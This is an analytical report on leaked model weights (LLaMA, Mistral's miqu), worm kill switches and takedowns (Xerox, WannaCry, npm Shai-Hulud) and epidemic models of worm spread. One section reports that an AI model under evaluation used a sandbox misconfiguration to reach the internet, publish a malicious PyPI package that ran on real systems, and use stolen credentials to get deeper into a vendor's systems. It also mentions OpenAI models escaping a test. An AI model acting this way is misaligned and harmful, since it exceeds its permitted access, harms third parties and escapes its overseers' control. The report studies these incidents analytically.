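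The senators' general complaint was stronger than their examples. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a pretend son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This was a real difference in safeguards, but a person can write that note in five minutes. Their examples of actual misuse of LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the withdrawn Alpaca demonstration. Their more serious cases involved an image generator and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had never released for download. They conceded that open access lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and that closed development could leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

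Defenders of wide access relied heavily on the second point. Di Ferrante thought that open systems would prevent a monopoly by companies like OpenAI. Presser expected people to have assistants at home trained on their own emails. He also expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, though he offered no calculation for the ratio. He thought that sharing weights might become dangerous at some point in the next ten years, but when asked to imagine amateurs experimenting with nuclear weapons in the basement, he answered that "we're not there yet".

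VentureBeat collected replies to the senators. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not think its release was an unacceptable risk, because the largest closed models were much more capable. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. His company ran RedPajama, so it had an interest in open models.

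Biderman, whose own group published open models, had a different objection to the leak. She said companies would share less of their work if researchers did not respect the conditions attached to it.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company also said it would continue open research.

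### What limited the harm

Some of the limits people counted on in March did not last the month. Early users got such poor output that many thought the model was bad. Presser found that Meta's sample code had unsuitable settings and nothing to discourage the model from repeating itself, and he shared better settings on 7 March, four days after the leak. Hardware requirements fell almost as fast, at least for the smaller models. The skill and equipment still needed to run the model kept out ordinary Internet users, who would have found ChatGPT easier, but were a poor barrier to a competent criminal.

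LLaMA's modest capability was a better limit on misuse. Its largest model was roughly as good as the best models of 2020 to 2022, and it was trained on public sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and published code. It could help someone write false news stories or crude phishing emails, but it provided little that was unavailable elsewhere. Fine-tuning made LLaMA easier to use but did not make it far more capable.

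Similar models were also available. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, both open, came out in 2022, but LLaMA was better. In June, Manning pointed out that Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, was better than LLaMA, and concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. His argument holds for the period after Falcon appeared, but it applies less well to the three months before that, when LLaMA was the most capable model that anyone could download.

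The vetting itself was a weak safeguard. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot that people prompted to write hate speech. He said he had downloaded the weights legitimately. If so, one of the best-known early abuses came through the approved channel rather than the torrent.

Nobody seems to have measured the total harm from the leak, which would have been difficult because a phishing email written with LLaMA looks like one written with another model or by a person. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so even a sharp rise in spam in the spring of 2023 would not have shown which model was responsible. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers at Princeton, wrote that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. They were writing within days of the leak, so their comment was about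 earlier models. They also did not count spam websites or cheating by students, which they did not regard as intended to cause harm.

The absence of recorded harm is some evidence that the leak did little damage. If LLaMA had made possible something large, sudden and hard to do without it, investigators would probably have noticed the connection, and the senators would have had a stronger example to cite than Tinder. But thousands of small frauds would not be noticed in this way, so the record cannot show that the total harm was small. Nor can it show that leaking a more capable model would do as little harm, since LLaMA's weakness was one of the main reasons to expect little harm from it.

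### Llama 2 and Meta's later policy

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Meta's *Llama 2* page offered models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to individuals, researchers and "businesses of all sizes". Users still had to accept a licence and request a link, but the links now expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads. Meta also offered the weights on Hugging Face, to which it had sent takedown requests in March.

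Meta might well have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak. Zuckerberg had committed the company to open research before the leak, and its chief AI scientist had said that open models were important to its commercial success, as the senators pointed out. The leak may still have influenced the decision, because Meta had seen that its restrictions did not hold and that outsiders were improving its models for free. In either case, the new model left much less reason to recall the old one.

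In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The company has since begun offering its leading models mainly through its own services, but it cannot control the Llama files that people already have.

Meta still pursues some Llama derivatives. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, an undated article on a small news site, a project called Heretic removed its Llama derivatives after a legal notice from Meta. The removal covered only the repositories under Heretic's control.

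### The Mistral leak of January 2024

Another model leaked in late January 2024, when an anonymous user put a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Others noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its own servers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

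As with LLaMA, the files had got out through someone the company trusted. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark. Users converted the compressed weights into a format suitable for further training and began building on them.

Mistral could dismiss this more easily than Meta could, because the model was already out of date and the company had itself released its first model the previous September by posting a torrent link. Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face take the file down.

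## Comparison cases in which a stop was available

People halted four other releases, at least in part, and comparing these with the main cases helps show which missing features mattered. Researchers at Xerox stopped their own runaway worm with a signal they had prepared in advance. In the other three cases, someone other than the makers intervened. A security researcher curbed the spread of WannaCry, a worm released in May 2017, by registering a web address. GitHub removed packages that a worm had infected in September 2025, and PyPI, the public library of Python packages, removed one that an AI model had uploaded during a badly configured test in 2026.

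### The worm at Xerox

Around 1980 the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and at night most of them ran only a memory test. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that ran on these idle machines. Each worm consisted of segments, each on its own machine, which regularly sent each other status reports. If a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and looked for a replacement. They contacted one machine after another until one reported that it was idle, then sent it a request to restart and load the program over the network.

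The Altos were built so that nobody could take over a busy machine remotely. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for using a disk, so that colleagues could leave their disks in the drives without worrying.

One night John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox PARC left a small worm running as a test, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. A restarted machine ran its memory test briefly before the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. Every new segment crashed at once, so the worm never reached its intended size and the surviving segments kept loading copies onto other machines. Nobody could tell which machines were still sending out copies, and some machines were in locked rooms.

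Shoch and Hupp had given every worm an emergency stop out of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about this kind of accident. When they used it, a separate control program sent a special packet over the network, and all running worms stopped. The paper does not say how long this took after they decided to use it. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building, and somebody had to walk to each one because nothing on the network could restart a crashed Alto.

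This is the closest of the four cases to a recall. It worked because the makers had planned for it and could reach every copy over the network, but it also needed some luck. The stop packet would have done nothing if the corruption had damaged the part of the program that listened for it. Shoch and Hupp also describe how disconnecting a cable could split a two-segment worm into two worms, each of which would then recruit a new partner. A stop packet sent on one side of such a break would not have reached the other.

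They later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shut down a worm that grew past a set limit. After the early tests, their worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

Shoch and Hupp also mention an older attempt at something like a recall. In the early 1970s a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, and a later version sometimes copied itself. Another program, Reaper, moved through the same network trying to find copies of Creeper and log them out. Shoch and Hupp don't say how many copies it found.

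### WannaCry's unregistered address

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between Windows computers with EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that NotPetya used about six weeks later. On 12 May 2017 it shut down hospital computer systems across the United Kingdom and forced hospitals to cancel major operations, as Hackaday (2017) reported.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCrypt tried to contact a web address made of a long string of random-looking letters. According to BugBoard's *WannaCrypt “Killswitch”*, the program quit if the request succeeded. If it failed, the program encrypted the user's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other vulnerable machines. Nobody had registered the address, so the request always failed.

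MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a researcher's account of the WannaCry outbreak. At about 10 a.m. he checked a British platform where security staff share reports of attacks and saw nothing significant. By about 2:30 p.m. the platform was full of reports from the health service, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*. He found an unregistered address in the program's code and registered it, hoping to measure the outbreak. Another researcher, Darien Huss, announced the same day that the program no longer ran, in a post reproduced by HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks*.

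Researchers often register addresses that malicious programs try to contact, because the incoming requests show roughly how many machines a program has reached and where they are. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register the address WannaCry tried to contact, and that MalwareTech was the first to do so. Anyone, including WannaCry's makers, could have stopped it by registering that address.

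It is uncertain whether the worm's makers meant the check as a kill switch. HotHardware says the author included it in case he ever wanted to stop the worm. Hackaday reports that it was a test for a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use to run suspicious programs. Such a machine may answer any web request, so a reply from a nonsense address would have been a sign that somebody was studying the program. Virus Bulletin treats the deliberate kill switch as one of several theories. The test for analysts seems likelier, because a maker who wanted a private way to stop the worm would hardly have chosen an address that anyone could buy.

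The registration did not help machines that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it protected others only if their request got through. On a computer that could reach its neighbours but not the wider Internet, the request would fail and the program would continue. The same would happen if an administrator had blocked the strange address as a precaution.

The registration also did not delete any copies or fix the Windows flaw, so copies could keep reaching unpatched machines, where they would contact the address and quit. The protection lasted only as long as somebody kept the address registered and the server running.

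By 15 May a new version of WannaCry was trying to contact a second address. The security company Check Point registered that address and then received about one connection a second. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) claims that this saved "thousands" of victims, but a single computer can connect many times, so the number of machines is a guess. The rest of the new version's code was much like the old, and whoever made it may have done little more than change the address. They could as easily have removed the check for an address. Microsoft's patches did not depend on the address, but owners had to install them.

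### The npm worm of 2025

JavaScript programmers install packages of other people's code, mostly from npm, a public registry that GitHub runs. On 14 September 2025 GitHub learned that a worm was spreading through npm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* explains that the attackers had taken over the accounts of people who maintain popular packages and added a script that ran whenever somebody installed one.

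The script searched the developer's computer for credentials such as passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, the worm could infect that developer's packages too, and the next person to install one could spread it further. It also posted the credentials in a new public GitHub repository with "Shai-Hulud" in the name, after the sandworms in *Dune*. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 16 September that the worm had infected at least 187 packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. Reports of 500 infected packages probably refer to versions.

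Unlike the Morris worm, which spread directly from host to host, Shai-Hulud had to pass through npm's servers to reach each new package, so GitHub could interrupt it without help from the owners of infected computers. GitHub deleted the infected versions and blocked uploads that matched the worm's known traces. This took at least two days, since Krebs on Security still described the worm as active on 16 September.

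Deleting a package from npm did not remove it from computers where people had installed it, or recover the stolen credentials, which anyone could have copied while they were public. The owners of the credentials could revoke them, a remedy Meta lacked with LLaMA. A stolen credential is useful only while some service accepts it, so revoking it makes every copy useless at once. But each owner had to find out what the worm had taken and revoke it. On 23 September 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, which told organisations to audit their secrets, remove applications they did not need and require stronger logins for every developer. Most of this was ordinary clean-up, like the work system managers did after the Morris worm in November 1988.

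Attackers can use an unrevoked credential to start another attack. In a separate case in 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish infected versions of two popular Python packages, litellm and telnyx, which collected more credentials from anyone who installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the token to a compromised security tool called Trivy.

GitHub says that Shai-Hulud could have caused an "endless stream of attacks" if the company and package maintainers had not acted in time. GitHub has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because each new victim could supply the credentials to infect others.

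Evidence about the later waves is weaker. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*, an unsigned web page, dates the first suspicious releases of one wave to 20 April 2026. It says the attackers never broke into the registries but used credentials stolen from developers and automated build systems, which let them attach genuine certificates of origin to malicious packages. The page also reports, citing Microsoft, that the malware could wipe a computer's files after a security team revoked the stolen credentials, though it is unclear how many computers this affected. If the report is right, the attackers had made revocation, the owners' main remedy, dangerous, and defenders would need to disconnect an infected computer before revoking anything.

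### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said there was no Internet access, but an outside company called Irregular had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration in it left a connection open.

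The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It registered a real PyPI account with a free email address and published a malicious package under that name. About an hour later, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the security company's systems.

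In a longer assessment, Anthropic added that the model had published three versions of the package and had used the credentials to get into a vendor's live database. Anthropic believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors. On 10 September it corrected the time PyPI took to remove the package, from about 90 minutes to less than an hour.

Anthropic had no part in the removal because it did not know about the upload. It could presumably have deleted the package through the account that the model had registered, but nobody was watching the run closely enough to notice. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and found this incident and two others the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. The July account does not give the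 date of the upload, so readers cannot tell how long the company took to find it. Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

The removal prevented further downloads, but it did not take back the scanner's credentials or stop the model. Claude Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

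PyPI also has a slower procedure for suspicious packages. Since August 2024, its administrators have been able to quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it during an investigation. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook counts about 140 quarantines. PyPI now publishes each project's status in a form that installers and mirrors, the sites that keep copies of its packages, can read automatically. PyPI can use this to warn mirror operators and users, but it cannot make them delete anything.

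OSV's *MAL-2026-6415* (2026), a public advisory about a different malicious package, warns that even if the owner removes the package, other malicious software may remain, because an outsider may have taken full control of the computer.

The package's name may explain better than its quick removal why so few systems ran it. The name came from a fictional company's instructions, so hardly anyone had a reason to install the package except companies that test every new one. In the forum discussion *liteLLM compromised?*, one commenter says that mirrors download every PyPI package automatically, so download counts for malware generally exaggerate the number of victims. An hour online would have mattered much more for a popular package. Still, the theft from the scanner shows that an automated download can have a real victim.

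### Comparing the stops

| Case | Way to signal running copies | Central host | Response of the copies | Damage before the stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xerox worm | Stop packet on the local network | None | All stopped | About 100 crashed machines |
| WannaCry | Reply from the registered address | None | Quit before encrypting, if the reply arrived | Encrypted files, including at British hospitals |
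| npm worm | None that GitHub could use | npm | None; GitHub deleted the packages from npm | At least 187 infected packages and many stolen credentials |
| PyPI package | None | PyPI | None; PyPI deleted its own copy | 15 systems and one company's credentials |

Morris had no way to signal his copies, and the Xerox case suggests that a stop signal could have helped him. It would not have been enough by itself, because it could not have reached copies at sites that had disconnected. Any administrator who discovered the signal might also have used it, which Morris would not have wanted. Shoch and Hupp had no opponents and did not have to worry about who else might use their signal.

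A stranger could use WannaCry's check because it was open to everyone. A hostile maker could add a signature check so that copies would accept a stop signal only from the maker, and defenders would then depend on the maker's goodwill. Stuxnet's stop date needed no signal, but its makers had set it years ahead.

Shutting down a central host stops software only to the extent that its copies depend on that host. Deleting packages from npm stopped them from infecting more developers, but closing the M.E.Doc server could not stop NotPetya inside a company it had already entered.

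Meta closed its LLaMA link almost as quickly as PyPI removed the package, but closing the link achieved far less. People who had LLaMA wanted to keep and share it, whereas almost nobody who found the PyPI package on their computer would have wanted to keep it. Owners who want a program gone will do much of the clean-up once they know about it. Demand for LLaMA was probably a bigger obstacle for Meta than the lack of a kill switch.

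A stop also saves less when damage follows infection quickly. The npm worm could steal credentials as soon as a user installed a package, and WannaCry encrypted files shortly after it arrived. NotPetya left slightly more time, but not enough for Maersk's staff to disconnect their network. The Xerox worm could run all night without destroying anyone's work, because Shoch and Hupp had left out any code that could write to a disk.

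None of these four cases involved model weights, and they cannot show how often a built-in stop works, because a stop that failed would probably have left little to write about. Most of the evidence comes from those who did the stopping: Shoch and Hupp, MalwareTech, GitHub and, for PyPI's removal, Anthropic.

The comparison cases also cannot be used to isolate the effect of one feature, because each differs from the main cases in several ways. WannaCry and NotPetya are the closest pair, since they used the same exploit and only WannaCry had a check that an outsider could use to stop it. But they selected victims so differently that a working switch would have had to do something different in each, and anyone looking for one in NotPetya would have had much less time to find it.

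## Models and measurements of how worms spread and die out

People fought the Morris worm by patching, restarting and unplugging machines on the same night, so the record doesn't show the separate effect of each measure. Researchers can estimate them with a mathematical model if its assumptions fit the worm. The usual model comes from the study of infectious disease. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 University of California, San Diego paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, traces the model's use on malicious software back to 1991.

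### The epidemic model

The model follows one quantity, i, the infected share of all the hosts that have the flaw the worm exploits. The contact rate, β, is the average number of those hosts that one infected host reaches in an hour, including any that already have the worm. The removal rate, δ, is the share of infected hosts that their owners clean in an hour. The infected share then changes at the rate

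di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

The first term counts new infections. Each infected host makes β contacts an hour, but only a fraction 1 − i of those contacts reach a clean host. The second term subtracts the hosts that owners have cleaned.

When a worm is new, almost every vulnerable host is clean, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the rate is roughly (β − δ)i. A host stays infected for 1/δ hours on average before somebody cleans it, and infects about β/δ others in that time. The worm grows if this number is more than one (β > δ) and dies out if it is less than one (β < δ).

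Suppose β is 2 and δ is 0.5. Each copy lasts two hours on average and infects four hosts while nearly all the others are still clean. Growth stops when 75 per cent of hosts have the worm, since β(1 − i) then equals δ. The infection stays at that level indefinitely, because in this version of the model a cleaned host can catch the worm again, as a host can if somebody restarts it without patching it. Spafford found that the Morris worm could also attack the same machines again, because a copy that had run for more than 12 hours cleared its record of infected and immune hosts.

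A patch removes a host from the vulnerable population. If owners in this example patch three-quarters of the vulnerable hosts before the worm arrives, β falls from 2 to 0.5 and the worm cannot grow. The unpatched quarter also benefits.

### A rough estimate for the Morris worm

If one Morris infection became 6,000 in 12 hours, the number doubled about 12.5 times, or about once an hour. The growth rate, β − δ, would then be about 0.72 per hour.

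The estimate is very rough, mainly because nobody knows when the count peaked. If it took eight hours instead of 12, the doubling time was 38 minutes, and if it took a day, almost two hours. Spafford's chronology records when sites noticed the worm, not how many hosts were infected at each point. The final count matters less. Halving it to 3,000, the low end of the usual range, removes only one doubling and changes the doubling time from 57 minutes to 62.

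The best measurement of the share of machines infected comes from one site. At noon on 3 November, SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

The model also assumes that an infected host is equally likely to contact every other host. The Morris worm took its targets from lists, so it moved quickly among machines that trusted one another and may have reached others late or never.

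### Code Red and Slammer

Worms that pick addresses at random fit the model much better and are easier to count. Code Red, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, appeared on 12 July 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, used traffic recorded at 1/256 of the Internet address space, a block of unused addresses where no legitimate traffic should arrive. An infected host sent about 11 probes a second, so on average one would hit the block every 23 seconds. The study counted a host as infected once it had sent at least two probes to nonexistent addresses.

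The first version spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same value and therefore attacked the same list of addresses. A version that appeared on 19 July was identical except that each copy started from a different value. It infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. Both versions used the same exploit against the same vulnerable hosts and differed only in their contact rate.

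Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch, from the 20th of each month, to flooding the White House website with traffic. This limited the harm, but growth was already slowing. The worm returned on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, fewer than in July. The researchers attribute the drop to patching, which they measured by testing 10,000 of the original addresses every day. In late July the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. The patching figures cover only machines that responded to the tests, and some addresses had probably passed to other computers.

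Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available for six months. Code Red had to wait for a reply before sending its code, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply. Each copy could therefore send packets as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. They saw 74,856 infected addresses and call this a lower bound, because faults in the worm's random number generator prevented some copies from ever probing the networks they were watching.

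The model closely fitted Slammer's spread in the first minutes. After about three minutes, the worm had filled so many connections that its copies were competing for bandwidth, so β was no longer constant. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but protected almost no vulnerable hosts, because the worm had already reached nearly all of them.

| Worm | Infected | Growth rate | Average time for one copy to make another | Time to double |
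| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 hosts | 0.72 per hour | 83 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 addresses | 1.6 per hour | 37 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 hosts | 7 per minute | 8.6 seconds | 6 seconds |

The growth rates for Code Red and Slammer come from the researchers' own model fits, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates. The widely repeated doubling times of 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer come from the Slammer analysis. They appear to be the times one copy took to make another. The whole population doubles sooner than that, because the new copies also spread. Both figures are too long by about the same factor, so the conclusion that Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster or more still holds.

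### How fast containment would have to act

Since people could not patch quickly enough, *Internet Quarantine* examines what automatic blocking could achieve. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts among 4.3 billion addresses, and each copy probed ten random addresses a second. Every probe that reached a vulnerable host infected it at once, and nobody cleaned or patched anything for 24 hours. The researchers ran at least 100 simulations for each setting and reported the 95th percentile, the level of infection that only one outbreak in 20 would exceed. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable hosts after a day.

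In the most favourable simulation, every host on the Internet took part and learned of each infection at the same moment. Blocking all traffic from addresses known to be infected stopped the worm only if each block took effect within 20 minutes of infection. A rough calculation gives the same limit. An infected host sending ten probes a second across 4.3 billion addresses, 360,000 of them vulnerable, infects about three others an hour, or one every 20 minutes. If it is blocked sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out. The real Code Red spread at about half the simulated rate, so defenders would have had somewhat longer.

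Blocking by content, or discarding any packet that contains the worm's code, allowed two hours to respond. One description of the worm is enough to block all its copies, whereas a list of infected addresses always lags behind the latest infections. Content blocking fails if the worm rewrites its code as it spreads.

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To keep infections to 10 per cent, content blocking had to start within 18 minutes if each infected host sent 100 probes a second, and within about two minutes if each sent 1,000. Slammer's contact rate was close to that of the faster worm, because 75,000 hosts sending 4,000 probes a second find victims about as often as 360,000 hosts sending 830.

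Containment was harder still when filters covered only part of the network. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of three-quarters of customer networks let the simulated Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filters at the 40 largest Internet providers kept infections below 5 per cent, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable hosts. In the simple model, a worm confined to the remaining 1 per cent would still grow at a rate of about 0.33 per hour, enough to multiply nearly 3,000-fold in a day.

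The simulations give minimum requirements under generous assumptions, and they do not test any real system.

### Six years of Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited. Every day each copy generated 250 new web addresses by a fixed rule and tried to contact them, and its makers needed to register only one to send instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the rule and registered or blocked the addresses first. They pointed the registered ones at their own servers, called sinkholes. Unlike WannaCry, Conficker kept running when a registered address answered, and its copies made contact again the next day.

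Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 to study the clean-up of Conficker in 62 countries. The worm's makers had largely abandoned it, so the figures mostly reflect what the owners of infected machines did. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch, when the worm had probably run out of unprotected machines. In the median country they then fell by 37 per cent a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended.

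Several governments had backed centres that told Internet providers about infected customers and helped people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on the speed of clean-up, but only a handful of countries had one, so their test could easily have missed a modest effect. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because the sinkhole had made it harmless, and staff at the German centre said much of the country's response came before the centre opened. Two North American providers that warned customers reported that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers.

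In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems most of its victims ran. Owners of infected computers were therefore less likely than average to replace them. Countries with more unlicensed software had much higher peaks of infection, perhaps because users of unlicensed Windows often turn off automatic updates.

The researchers tried the epidemic model but decided against it. Its constant rates may be close enough for a few days but not for six years, and different combinations of rates fitted the same data equally well. They instead used a growth curve followed by a steady percentage decline. That decline measures removals minus new infections, so it is also not δ, and owners may have been cleaning machines much faster than the totals fell.

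Worms can last for years. DomainTools, a security company, reported more than 700,000 addresses still contacting Conficker's servers nearly seven years after the worm appeared. That figure is about a decade old and is for addresses rather than machines.

Mozi, a more recent case that has spread among home routers and video recorders since 2019, came closer to a recall. In late 2023 somebody used its own update channel to send out a program that removed and replaced the malware. Nobody has established whether the makers or the Chinese authorities did this. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Other researchers had found daily averages of about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019, though differences in method make it hard to tell how much the update reduced infections. Mozi still spreads through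 the same flaws, in devices that owners have not patched and that some manufacturers no longer support. In the model's terms, contacts among the remaining devices still seem to make up for removals.

### What captured domains miss

A sinkhole records addresses, and their number can differ greatly from the number of machines. German providers typically gave customers a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear under seven addresses in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. The Conficker sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009. Asghari and colleagues avoided most of this inflation by counting addresses per hour. An hourly count misses every machine that is switched off or silent at the time, but it shows the trend fairly well.

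Counting addresses gives too low a figure when many machines share one address. The researchers excluded India because providers there widely put customers behind shared addresses. A sinkhole also misses machines behind firewalls that block the outgoing request, and it records nothing while its own servers are down, which in one case lasted several weeks. Some owners of captured domains never handed over their logs.

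Researchers need another way to measure a worm that does not contact a domain. Copies of Mozi keep lists of one another, so Mohammed and colleagues requested those lists from infected devices. They also recorded attacks on a few thousand monitored addresses. The lists revealed far more devices than the attacks did. Of the roughly 172,700 devices that had never attacked the monitored addresses, all but 6,065 sent traffic to a larger set of unused addresses. The smaller set had missed most of the infected devices, although this traffic does not prove that each device was still spreading Mozi.

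### The model and leaked weights

The same equation can describe a leaked weights file if i is the share of interested people who hold a copy, β is the rate at which holders pass it on and δ is the rate at which they delete it. Nobody has measured these rates for LLaMA or any other leaked model, so what follows is an argument from the equation.

People who download weights usually want to keep them, so δ may be close to zero. Defenders can end a worm by pushing β below δ, but if δ is almost zero they would have to stop nearly all copying. Takedown notices lower β, so they can slow the growth in the number of holders but not reduce that number.

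A patch reduces the number of computers a worm can infect, but not the number of people who might download a file. Copying a file doesn't use up its potential holders either, because people who delete it can download it again and new people can become interested. The number of potential holders of LLaMA grew within days of the leak, when compression let people run it on home computers.

If 10,000 people hold a file and 5 per cent of the remaining holders delete it each year, about 6,000 would still have it after ten years. Even at Conficker's faster rate of decline, about 100 would still have it, and any one of them could post it again.

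The number of copies is also a weaker indicator of harm for a model than for a worm. How often people run a model depends on how useful it is compared with the alternatives. Use could fall almost to nothing, or rise after someone published a better way to fine-tune the model, while the number of copies hardly changed.

Files probably don't last as long as the argument implies, because large files take up space, disks fail, and people stop sharing torrents. Patches can also block particular uses of a model. If somebody uses a model to find flaws in other software, fixing those flaws protects the people who run that software, though people can still use the model to look for others.

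Checking the argument would be difficult, because a weights file does not contact a server, so a sinkhole would record nothing. Download counts, like address counts, can be too high or too low, because one person may download a file ten times and one download may be copied a thousand times. Counting the computers in a torrent would show how many people were sharing the file at that moment, but not how many had kept it.

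## What the damage figures rest on

Almost every account of these cases cites 6,000 infected computers for the Morris worm and $10 billion of damage for NotPetya. The 6,000 seems to be one guess multiplied by another, and nobody has published how the $10 billion was calculated. Stuxnet and LLaMA have no well-known damage figure.

### Six thousand hosts

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) says the Morris worm "reportedly" infected "up to 6,000" computers. GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for counting, and traced the number to press accounts. These reportedly started from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. GAO pointed out that the proportion of vulnerable machines differed between sites.

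Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, remembers it differently. In *The Submarine* (Graham, 2005), an essay on how numbers get into newspapers, he says he was present when the figure was "cooked up". Someone guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. He doesn't mention MIT. He was writing more than 16 years after the worm, but he thanks Robert Morris for reading a draft. Both accounts could be true if the guess about the Internet began with somebody's impression of MIT.

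The guess that 60,000 computers were connected to the Internet was reasonable, since GAO gives a similar number for early 1989. The guess that the worm infected 10 per cent of them is weaker, and nobody can check it now because, as Graham says, people got rid of the worm by restarting their machines, which destroyed the evidence.

A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines was a more accurate estimate than 6,000. The researcher's estimate at least used reports from more than one site, though people with infected machines may have been more likely to answer. It is safe to say that the worm infected thousands of hosts, but the figure of 6,000 is uncertain.

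### What the Morris worm cost

The first dollar figure came within days. Galperin's *Computer `Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported an estimate of $2 million from Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert visiting the university. Stoll counted both computer downtime and the labour of removing the worm. The article gives midnight as the release time, three hours after the first reports of the worm in GAO's chronology, so basic facts were still unclear when the figure appeared.

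GAO's Harvard researcher, probably Stoll, estimated the damage at $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly for staff time.

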